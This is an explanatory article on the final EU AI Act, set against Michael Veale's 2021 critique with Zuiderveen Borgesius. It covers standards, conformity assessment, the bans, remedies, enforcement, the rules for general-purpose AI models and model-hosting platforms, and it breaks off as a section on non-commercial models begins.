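# Michael Veale on the final EU AI Act and its rules for general-purpose AI

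## The AI Act, the 2023 deal and Veale's part in the debate

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then negotiated the text and reached a political deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

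Michael Veale is a professor of technology law and policy at University College London (UCL). Three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) gave the draft a mixed review in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They thought it sensible to set different rules for different levels of risk, but found some provisions with surprising legal effects and others that might largely fail to achieve their goals. They drew on four decades of EU product safety law, and the Act is hard to follow without some idea of how that law works.

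### What the Act regulates

The Act sorts AI systems by risk, which depends mostly on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels. The highest covers banned practices, such as social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. Eight bans took effect in February 2025. A later amendment added a ninth, which applies from December 2026 and covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

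High-risk systems, the level below the bans, may go on the market if they meet a list of detailed requirements. They include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, systems that score exams or decide who gets a loan, and AI used as a safety part in certain regulated products, for example in robot-assisted surgery. The third level mainly requires disclosure. For instance, a chatbot's users must be able to know that they are talking to a machine. The Act adds almost no new duties for the remaining systems, and the Commission expects most AI to fall into this last group.

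Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer and has fewer duties. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Those rules were not in the 2021 draft, and the dispute over them nearly stopped the law from passing.

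### How EU product safety law works

Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain to American lawyers that the Act has Europe's product safety regime at its core. The EU has long used this regime for goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. Legislators write broad requirements into the law and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. In most cases, the manufacturer then checks its own product before selling it.

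The same applies to AI. A company that sells CV-sorting software, for example, must ensure that the software reaches an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no figure and prescribes no test. It also requires risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping and human oversight in general terms. Legislators left these gaps on purpose. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains, they expected technical experts to fill them in and to update the standards as the state of the art advanced.

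Such a standard becomes a harmonised standard when a European standards body writes it at the Commission's request and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following it is voluntary, but the authorities presume that a provider who does so complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. This is known as the presumption of conformity. A provider who uses another method must be ready to show that it satisfies the law.

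Next the company checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and applies the CE mark. For CV-sorting software, no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale. Some other systems must be checked by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. Remote biometric identification is the main case among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, but even there a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can choose self-assessment. AI inside a medical device goes through the checks already required under medical device law. Once a system is on sale, a national market surveillance authority can ask for the documents and order the provider to fix or withdraw it.

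Product laws of this kind also tend to bar member states from adding their own rules, so that a product lawful in one country can be sold in all of them. Lawyers call this maximum harmonisation. It is easier to justify for lifts than for AI, where it could limit what national parliaments may do about a technology used in hiring, policing and welfare. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this point, among others, in 2021.

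The method does not suit AI perfectly. Engineers can agree on how much weight a lift cable must hold, but there is no comparable agreement on how much bias in a CV sorter is too much. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, judged that precise standards were difficult to write for such a new and complex technology, and pointed to discrimination and invasion of privacy as harms that are hard to address with standards. Without a usable standard, a provider has only the broad wording of the Act to follow.

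General-purpose models posed a more basic problem. The common framework for EU product laws assumes that a product has a specific purpose, as *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out, and a large language model has none. The same model can rank job applicants or write a birthday poem. A law that assigns duties according to purpose would apply to the company that turns the model into a recruitment tool, but might not apply to the company that made the model.

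### From the proposal to the deal

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The proposal did not deal precisely with foundation models, as most people in the 2023 debate called general-purpose models. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, traces the later conflict to that omission. The Council adopted its own amendments in late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January 2023 it had many millions of users.

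Parliament therefore took its position under quite different conditions. On 11 May 2023 its internal market and civil liberties committees agreed a text with new obligations for providers of foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) described these obligations as perhaps the most significant departure from the Commission's and the Council's drafts. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) later described the amendments as "knitted with a hot needle", a German idiom for hasty work, and as an attempt to keep the law from being out of date before it passed.

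The three institutions then met in a trilogue, the closed negotiation in which they settle the text of an EU law. Parliament and Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. Providers would have had to let testers attack a model before release and let outside auditors examine it afterwards. On 10 November 2023 the talks stalled and Parliament's officials walked out, because Germany, France and Italy refused to accept binding rules of this sort. The three countries wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

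*BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, an opinion piece published on Verfassungsblog on 5 December 2023, attributed the three governments' position to pressure from companies including Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France. Its main objection was that without binding duties on model makers, compliance costs and liability would pass to the thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that adapt the models, even though a flaw in a model can spread into everything built on it. The piece also asked how a code could be mandatory without sanctions. It dismissed the fear of falling behind American and Chinese competitors as a lobbying line. That dismissal was too quick, since a government can worry about its few domestic model makers without being lobbied, but the point about costs holds whatever the three governments' motives were.

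The last round of talks opened on Wednesday 6 December, and the negotiators announced a deal late on Friday 8 December, though some accounts date it to the 9th. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* called the three days of talks unprecedented, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, counted more than 36 hours of negotiation. The deal kept binding rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable. EDRi's *EU AI Act* statement welcomed some protections for fundamental rights but concluded that the law as a whole had fallen short of putting people first.

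### From the deal to the law

The December agreement was provisional and political, and officials spent the following weeks turning it into legal text. The public first saw that text through a leak on Monday 22 January 2024, when Luca Bertuzzi, technology editor of the news site Euractiv, posted an 892-page table comparing the agreed wording with the three institutions' earlier versions. Laura Caroli, an adviser in the Parliament, then posted a clean text of 258 pages. Governments had received the document only the afternoon before, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and Bertuzzi reported that national delegates would not have time to analyse all of it. The leak gave outside lawyers their first real chance to check the December announcements against the articles.

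France was still considering whether to assemble a blocking minority. EU officials nonetheless saw "no chance" of the text failing, according to Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024). On 24 January the Commission went ahead and set up the AI Office, its department for supervising general-purpose models. Two days later Belgium, which then held the Council presidency, officially circulated the final compromise. All 27 member states endorsed it on 2 February, as White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024) reported. After that only editorial changes remained, such as renumbering the articles, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

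The encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence Act* dates Parliament's formal vote to 13 March 2024, the Council's to 21 May, publication in the Official Journal to 12 July, and the Act's entry into force to 1 August.

The Act's bans applied six months after it entered into force and the duties on general-purpose models after twelve, while most of the remaining rules were due to apply in August 2026. High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law got 36 months, a longer delay that had attracted little notice in December. Legislators have since moved some of these dates. In May 2026 they provisionally agreed to postpone the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, until 2 December 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital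 Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "Digital Omnibus on AI", appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026.

### Veale's part in the debate

Veale works in UCL's Faculty of Laws and is a fellow of the Institute for Information Law at the University of Amsterdam. He currently focuses on machine learning and technologies meant to protect privacy. re:publica's *Michael Veale*, an earlier speaker profile, lists the European Commission among the organisations he has consulted for.

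The 2021 paper had readers well outside law faculties. Veale's own list, in *Publications*, includes coverage by Politico, the New York Times and the European Parliament, as well as consultation responses that drew on the paper from Amnesty International, EDRi, Access Now and other groups. The list is good evidence that people close to the negotiations knew the paper, but not that it influenced the Act's text.

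Two talks by Veale are on record from the months between the deal and the Act's entry into force. He gave the first at a research seminar in the Netherlands on 28 February 2024, less than four weeks after the member states endorsed the deal. Maastricht University's *Globalisation & Law Network seminar with Michael Veale* summarises the talk, which began with a 2023 paper he wrote with Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh. The three argue that AI tools come out of supply chains in which several companies each shape what the final product does. Responsibility is spread among these companies, but each sees only a small part of the chain, so emerging legal frameworks may fail to hold the right one to account. Negotiators in the trilogue had just fought over a version of this problem, namely how much to require of model makers and how much of the firms that build on their models. However, the university's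 summary does not apply the argument to the AI Act or report any opinion on the December deal.

The second half of the seminar was about websites where people share AI models. Veale and Robert Gorwa had studied how three of them, Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, handle uploads that could be used for illegal or harmful purposes. The sites had begun to use licences and restrictions on access. Veale argued that effective moderation would require far more capacity to analyse models, and that the sites could get some of it by giving part of the work to outsiders. Veale (2024) returned to the subject in *Governing AI's Intermediaries*, a lecture that Northeastern University's law school posted on 2 April 2024. The lecture asked which of the challenges in AI's emerging business models were really new. The school's short description of it also contains no verdict on the deal.

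On 18 November 2025, Veale (2025) announced on Bluesky a paper of about 50 pages on the duties of general-purpose model providers, written with the legal scholar João Pedro Quintais. He wrote that they had found "so many tensions, loopholes, inconsistencies and more". His comment was about the adopted rules for models and came almost two years after the December 2023 deal, so it does not show what he thought of the compromise at the time.

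The EU is slow to publish clean versions of laws it has amended, and sometimes never does. After the 2026 changes, Veale therefore posted an unofficial consolidated text of the Act, *AI Act as amended by Omnibus (Recast, original and redline)*, for anyone to use.

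## What the final Act changed in the parts Veale had criticised

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius published their criticisms in July 2021, when the Commission's draft was the only text. The adopted law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), addresses several of them, but mostly outside the product safety framework that worried the two authors most. According to their hosts' summaries, Veale's talks in early 2024 did not revisit these points, so the assessments below of how far each change goes are not Veale's.

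### Who writes the detailed rules

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies that write European technical standards, arguably the most important actors in the 2021 draft, although the draft never mentioned them. Providers would be free to ignore a harmonised standard, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected few to do so, because a standard is cheaper to follow and legally safer, and because the broad requirements in EU product laws are often too vague to apply directly. They concluded that the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies.

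They objected partly on democratic grounds, because consumer groups rarely have the money or experience to take part in standard-setting and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the result. There was also a constitutional problem, because EU case law limits how far the Commission can hand rule-making power to private bodies, and the Court of Justice had slowly begun to scrutinise standards bodies. They warned that if the Court went further, it might find the whole arrangement unlawful, and that having engineers write standards on fundamental rights would make such a challenge more likely.

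Article 40 of the final Act keeps the presumption of conformity and adds that those involved in standard-setting must seek a balanced representation of interests and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders. But this requirement refers back to the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had already doubted in 2021 that existing efforts under that regulation would bring in the communities affected by AI.

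Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself as a fallback. One permitted ground, which appears to answer the criticism directly, is that the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. But the power is narrower than in the draft, which let the Commission step in whenever it considered the existing standards insufficient. Under the final text, the Commission must first have requested a standard, and it may act only if it has not published a reference to a suitable one and does not expect to within a reasonable period. Once a standard is officially recognised, the Commission can no longer use Article 41 to replace it.

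The Court of Justice dealt with a related complaint, that companies and the public had to pay to read the rules. In 2021 a standard usually cost a few hundred euros. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, and the Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court ruled for the two groups. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest therefore justified disclosing them. One of the four, on children's chemistry sets, was also an example in the 2021 paper. The judgment helps small firms and campaign groups read the rules but gives them no say in writing them. It may also strengthen the constitutional objection, since it is harder to defend letting private bodies write a text that the Court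 treats as law.

### Late standards and the 2026 delay

In 2021, the Commission expected the first AI standards to appear in 2024 or 2025, in time for the Act to apply. The standards came too slowly, so the legislators postponed the duties. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the duties for the Annex III uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

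The recitals, the explanatory preamble to the amending law, attribute the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow appointment of national authorities. They also state that keeping the old date risked significantly increasing companies' costs. This is good evidence for what Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had argued five years earlier. If companies could comply simply by reading the Act's requirements and applying them, missing standards would hardly justify a delay of sixteen months. However, the missing authorities were a separate reason for the delay, which weakens this evidence.

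The amendments also stop the high-risk rules from applying directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The amendments narrow the definition of "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. They also increase the reliance on standards, because the Commission must now ask the standards bodies for further documents that let a manufacturer satisfy the AI Act and the older product laws together.

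### When an outside body must check a system

The 2021 draft had pages of rules on notified bodies but required one in almost no situations. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that, among the uses in Annex III, only remote biometric identification would initially need an outside check, and only until harmonised standards or common specifications existed. They suggested that notified bodies set up under the AI Act might never be needed, because the Commission hoped to have standards ready before the law applied.

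Article 43 of the final Act largely keeps this scheme, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page shows. Biometrics is the first of eight areas in Annex III. In the other seven, which include recruitment, education and policing, the provider always assesses itself.

A company that sells software for matching faces on CCTV footage against a watch list may or may not need a notified body, depending mostly on the state of the standards.

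| Situation | 2021 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| No harmonised standard or common specification exists | Notified body | Notified body |
| A standard exists and the company applies all of it | Self-assessment is enough | Company chooses between self-assessment and a notified body |
| A standard exists and the company applies only part of it | Notified body | Notified body |
| The Commission has recognised a standard with a restriction | No specific rule | Notified body, for the restricted part |
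| Common specifications exist and the company does not apply them | No specific rule | Notified body |

If the company intends the system for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, a public authority replaces the notified body. The draft had a similar rule. The final Act also puts emotion recognition and some biometric categorisation under the biometrics heading, so more products could need an outside check, though their providers can also avoid it by fully applying a standard.

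The 2021 prediction could therefore still come true, and the postponement makes this more likely. If the duties had applied in August 2026 without a usable standard, the company would have had to go to a notified body before selling a new system. It now has until December 2027, and a standard may exist by then. Under a transitional rule that the 2026 amendments clarified, if the company lawfully places one unit on the market before the new date, it may also keep selling the same design without certification until it significantly changes that design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

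The final Act keeps an exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. A system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had also questioned this exemption, pointing out that many machine learning systems would fall within it and asking whether they should.

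The case for self-assessment is that the manufacturer knows the design and production process best, a principle behind the EU's 2008 framework for product laws. This has some force for AI, where an outside auditor would need access to the training data and staff who understand it. Article 43 also lets the Commission extend outside checks to the other seven areas by secondary legislation, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The argument for self-assessment is weaker where nobody reports faults to the provider. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that software misread their CV.

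Other scholars gave more weight to the fact that the EU had legislated at all. In a statement dated 9 December 2023, Hacker (2023) praised several elements of the deal and called for public investment so that Europe would not depend on foreign AI models as it had on imported oil and gas. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* called the Act a landmark and contrasted its binding rules with the ethics guidelines that make up most AI regulation elsewhere. These points do not settle whether providers should check their own systems, but the alternative in 2023 might have been a weaker law or none.

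### The bans on manipulation and social scoring

The legislators rewrote the bans more thoroughly. The draft prohibited AI that used subliminal techniques, or exploited a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability, "in order to" distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. One of the Commission's examples was an inaudible sound played in truck cabs to make drivers work longer than was safe. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought such examples bordered on the fantastical. They argued that real manipulation often causes damage gradually, with no single event serious enough to count as harm. They also argued that few vendors would admit that they intended to manipulate people, and that a vendor could avoid the ban by selling a general-purpose tool for the customer to configure.

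The final Article 5 covers systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. This answers much of the objection about intent, although the text still refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. The article also adds deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and the exploitation of a person's social or economic situation, and the recitals mention financial harm and harm that accumulates over time. The harm requirement is stricter in one respect, because the harm must now be "significant". For subliminal and deceptive techniques, the system must also have led people into a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A regulator would find that hard to prove against, say, an app built to keep teenagers scrolling.

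The 2026 amendments treat configurable tools differently, but only for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the new ban if it intends its system to produce such material, or if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it. A provider can therefore no longer escape this ban by denying bad intent, but the ban on manipulation has no comparable clause.

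Veale had criticised the draft ban on social scoring for covering only scores used by public authorities or on their behalf. He saw no clear reason for this limit, since private firms control delivery, telecommunications and transport, and exclusion from these can do as much harm as losing a public service. The final ban also covers private companies, which fully addresses this criticism. It also drops the draft's undefined term "trustworthiness" and refers instead to scores based on social behaviour or personal characteristics.

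Two other difficulties remain. The ban still depends partly on whether a score leads to bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had asked whether credit card records and welfare payments share a context because both involve money, and the final wording does not settle this. The score must also still "lead to" the bad treatment. In 2021 they predicted that vendors would blame their customers, and that customers would reply that the score was never decisive.

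The draft restricted live facial recognition by police in public places, but it did not stop European firms from selling such systems to governments abroad. The final ban still covers only use, so this gap remains. Two related complaints had more effect. The 2021 restriction applied only to live systems, but police who identify a suspect from recorded footage now generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority. Veale and his co-author had also warned that without any duty to publish how many authorisations police received, the public could hardly scrutinise them. National authorities must now report each year on the use of live systems, and the Commission publishes aggregate figures.

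### What member states may still regulate

In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also criticised the draft Act for maximum harmonisation. The draft imposed most of its duties on high-risk systems, but its stated aim was to harmonise the rules for all AI systems, and it defined AI broadly enough to include ordinary statistical software. They concluded that member states could lose the power to regulate many systems for which the EU itself had set no rules, which they called a "cliff edge". A national limit on AI's carbon footprint, for example, might not be allowed. They were also unsure whether France could keep its existing transparency rules for public-sector algorithms.

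The Court of Justice had avoided a similar problem in *Philip Morris*, a tobacco packaging case. It let member states go further than an EU directive because the directive harmonised only "certain aspects" of packaging. The draft AI Act had no such wording covering its whole scope.

The final Act narrows the definition of AI. Under Article 3(1), a system must infer from its inputs how to generate its outputs, and the recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A simple benefits calculator probably falls outside the Act, which would leave national parliaments free to regulate it. Machine learning systems that are not on the high-risk list remain covered, with few or no duties. The Act still lays down harmonised rules for the use of AI systems in general, and its first recital still rules out national restrictions that the Act does not explicitly authorise.

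The Act does authorise some stricter national rules. Article 2(11) allows laws and collective agreements that protect workers better when employers use AI. The authors had singled out employment, citing the *Viking* and *Laval* cases, in which the EU Court of Justice used free movement law against trade unions. A company could still bring such a challenge under the EU treaties, which the Act cannot override. Member states may also adopt stricter rules on remote biometric identification. These exceptions may weaken the case for stricter national rules on other uses, because a company could argue that the legislators meant to allow them only in the areas they named.

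Article 6(3), which was not in the draft, arguably makes the cliff edge between high-risk systems and others steeper. It exempts a system used in a high-risk area, such as recruitment, if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, documents that decision and registers the system in a public EU database. The 2026 amendments reduced the information it must register. An exempted system escapes the high-risk requirements but is still an AI system, so the same uncertainty applies to national rules for it.

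### What affected people can do

The 2021 draft gave people no right to complain to the authority in charge if an AI system had treated them unfairly. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius compared this with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets people complain and then go to court if the authority fails them. Such complaints had produced some of the most important European case law on technology companies, including a 2015 judgment that began with a complaint by an Austrian, Maximillian Schrems. GDPR enforcement was still slow, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected enforcement of the AI Act to be worse.

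The final Act creates a right to complain. The wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, lets any individual or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. The authority must take the complaint "into account" in its work and follow its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline for an answer and provides no specific route to court if the authority does nothing. According to the European Commission's *Recital 170* page, the legislators assumed that existing EU and national law already provides effective remedies. Remedies were also the weak point in 2021, when Veale and his co-author could point only to possible claims under national tort law.

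The 2026 amendments show what a stronger right might look like. When a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a system the Office supervises, the Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. A person who complains to the Office about the same system has no such guarantee.

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on most kinds of Annex III system. Someone affected can ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc welcomed the right but doubted that it would change much in practice, because it is limited to high-risk systems and the GDPR already has an equivalent. Unlike the draft, the Act also brings itself under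 the EU's law on collective actions, so consumer organisations can sue on behalf of groups of people.

The final Act also gives deployers more duties. Under the draft, an organisation using a high-risk system only had to follow the provider's instructions on human oversight, and the need for overseers with "competence, training and authority" appeared only in the recitals. The final Act requires deployers to use such overseers. Article 27 also requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. They must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow and how people can complain, and then notify the authority of the results. Since 2026 they may reuse parts of the data protection assessment that the GDPR already requires. Most private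 employers that use AI in hiring do not have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment.

### The authorities' independence and staff

Much of this depends on the market surveillance authorities. In 2021 Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that these are often government departments, with no guarantee of the independence that data protection authorities must have. Under the draft, they were still expected to look for undisclosed deepfakes on social networks and examine the algorithms used in the welfare state. The Commission estimated that enforcing the whole Act would take between one and 25 extra full-time staff at member state level. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this estimate "dangerously optimistic".

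Article 70 of the final Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and without bias. Member states must give them adequate money and enough permanent staff with expertise in AI, data protection and fundamental rights, and must report on these resources every two years, but the Act sets no minimum number of staff. It also doesn't generally require the authority to be separate from the government, although Article 74 requires data protection authorities, or bodies designated under the same conditions, to supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page lists wide powers, including access to data sets and source code, but an authority needs staff who can read the code to use them.

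The 2026 amendments moved some of the national authorities' work to the AI Office, including supervising AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises and impose fines, and should have more expertise than a small national regulator. But it is part of the Commission, so the transfer does little to make supervision more independent.

The 2024 text let equality bodies and other public agencies that protect fundamental rights demand a company's AI Act documentation themselves. Under the amended Article 77, they must ask the market surveillance authority, which obtains the documents for them, unless another law gives them direct access. If the authority is short of staff, their investigations will have to wait as well.

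## Which general-purpose models are covered and what their providers must do

Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that the 2021 draft left out general-purpose AI, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time. The Council took up the subject first. In November 2021 its presidency suggested that selling a general-purpose system should not, by itself, bring the seller under the Act. A year later the member states took nearly the opposite view, that such systems should meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements if customers could use them for high-risk purposes. Parliament's text of June 2023 instead gave the makers of foundation models duties of their own.

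Like Parliament's position, the December 2023 deal regulated models separately from the products built on them, but it imposed lighter duties on most models. For the most capable models, it added systemic risk, which *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes as a new risk category. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. According to LexBlog, they became enforceable for new models in August 2026 and will become enforceable for older ones in August 2027.

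### Which models count

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies whether the company offers the model as a download or only through an online service. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

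The definition sets no numerical threshold, so the Commission supplied one in guidelines of 18 July 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A FLOP is a single arithmetical operation, such as one multiplication. The threshold is a rule of thumb, since a very large model that only transcribes speech would exceed it but perform too few tasks to qualify. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

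The duties apply once a provider places a model on the EU market. Some companies sell only a finished product that runs on their model, such as a chatbot, and never offer the model separately. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points to a "rather hidden" sentence in Recital 97, under which a company that builds its own model into its own system and sells that system has also placed the model on the market. The guidelines quote the sentence but do not explain its limits.

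### What every provider must do

Article 53(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation, for the AI Office and national authorities to request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
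- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect opt-outs from data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Annex XI requires model providers to give the authorities information that Annex XII does not require them to give downstream providers, including the main design choices, the methods for detecting bias in the training data and the amount of computation used. Suppose a company builds CV-sorting software on someone else's language model. When the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to show that it has looked for bias in its data and dealt with it, but the model's maker need not tell it how, or whether, anyone checked the original training data for bias.

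The maker can also withhold trade secrets. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) accepts that this may be proportionate, but finds that in practice it can further reduce the technical information downstream providers receive. The company can test the model itself, which will reveal some biases, but this is a poor substitute for knowing what data the model was trained on.

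The public summary is meant for people outside the supply chain, such as authors who want to know whether a developer used their work. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. This does not show that most providers were breaking the law, because models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines for newer models were also not yet possible in January.

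### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the guidelines' figure for a general-purpose model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses rely on it.

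Article 55 adds four duties. According to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026), they include evaluating the model and testing it with deliberate attacks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against theft or tampering. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. Veale and Quintais (2025) do not discuss these provisions in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, because another part of the volume that will include their paper covers them. Their criticisms therefore concern only the basic duties.

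Industry groups objected in 2023 that regulating models abandoned the Act's risk-based approach, in which duties depend on use. This is a fair description of Article 53, whose duties apply however customers use the model, but those duties are mostly documentation. The more demanding duties begin at 10^25 FLOP and are based on capability instead of use. Computation is a crude measure of capability, which is probably why the Act lets providers contest the presumption that a model above the threshold is highly capable, and lets the Commission change the threshold.

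Others thought the deal's requirements for model makers were too weak. Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, welcomed the agreement as a whole but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open source. There is a good argument for stronger duties below the threshold. Article 53 requires a provider whose model was trained with 9×10^24 FLOP to document any tests it has run, but does not require it to run any or to secure the model. The firms that build on the model would then bear the consequences of its flaws, as the Verfassungsblog piece had warned just before the deal.

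### The websites that host models

Veale was writing about how AI models are distributed while the negotiators argued over their developers. Gorwa and Veale (2023) submitted *Moderating model marketplaces* on 27 November 2023, during the trilogue deadlock, and the journal accepted it on 13 January 2024. The published version cites the final Act, so they must have revised it later, but its discussion of distributors still cites the 2021 draft. The article is therefore evidence of Veale's thinking around the time of the deal, but not of his reaction to it.

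The article begins with a 2022 case in which Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, further trained an open language model called GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan. A chatbot running on the new model posted more than 30,000 messages there. Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. The site had no content policy for such a case, and its staff considered restricting access before deciding to block the model completely.

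Gorwa and Veale found that the AI Act generally fails to capture the role of model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face. Hugging Face neither develops the models its users upload nor uses them in the Act's sense. It might count as a "distributor", product law's term for a business that passes on products made by others, but they warned that this reading would conflict with the EU rules that limit a website's liability for what its users upload. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, offers little help because its strictest duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Hugging Face was probably smaller.

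Regulators still have some power over the sites. Gorwa and Veale point out that the EU's general market surveillance law, which also applies to AI, lets them order takedowns and require intermediaries to cooperate. This helps once a regulator knows about a harmful model, but it doesn't give uploaders a right to appeal or victims a procedure for complaining to the site. Gorwa and Veale suggested that future rules could cover complaints, due process and transparency.

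They also criticised the exemption for openly licensed AI, which ends when someone puts the AI into service for a high-risk purpose. They thought it "extremely unclear" when uploading a model designed for a certain purpose would count as putting it into service. Article 2(12) of the final Act contains this exemption, which covers AI systems. General-purpose models have a separate, narrower exemption, but the uncertainty remains for a model uploaded as part of a ready-made tool, such as one that ranks job applicants.

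The article also gives some support to industry's side of the argument. It cites a 2023 paper in which Hacker, with Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, found the AI Act too focused on the model itself and not enough on specific applications, so Hacker's criticism of the December deal was not just a call for heavier duties on every model. Gorwa and Veale did not say whether the duties on model makers should be heavier or lighter. They were more concerned with the companies between the maker and the public, which both sides had largely ignored.

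### Non-commercial models

Two years later, *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* examined the adopted rules. It concludes that the way the Act defines its scope may undermine its goals and create loopholes, and it identifies problems with non-commercial models, open-source models and fine-tuning along the supply chain. The examples and calculations below, which are not taken from Veale and Quintais, show how each problem can arise under the Act and the guidelines.

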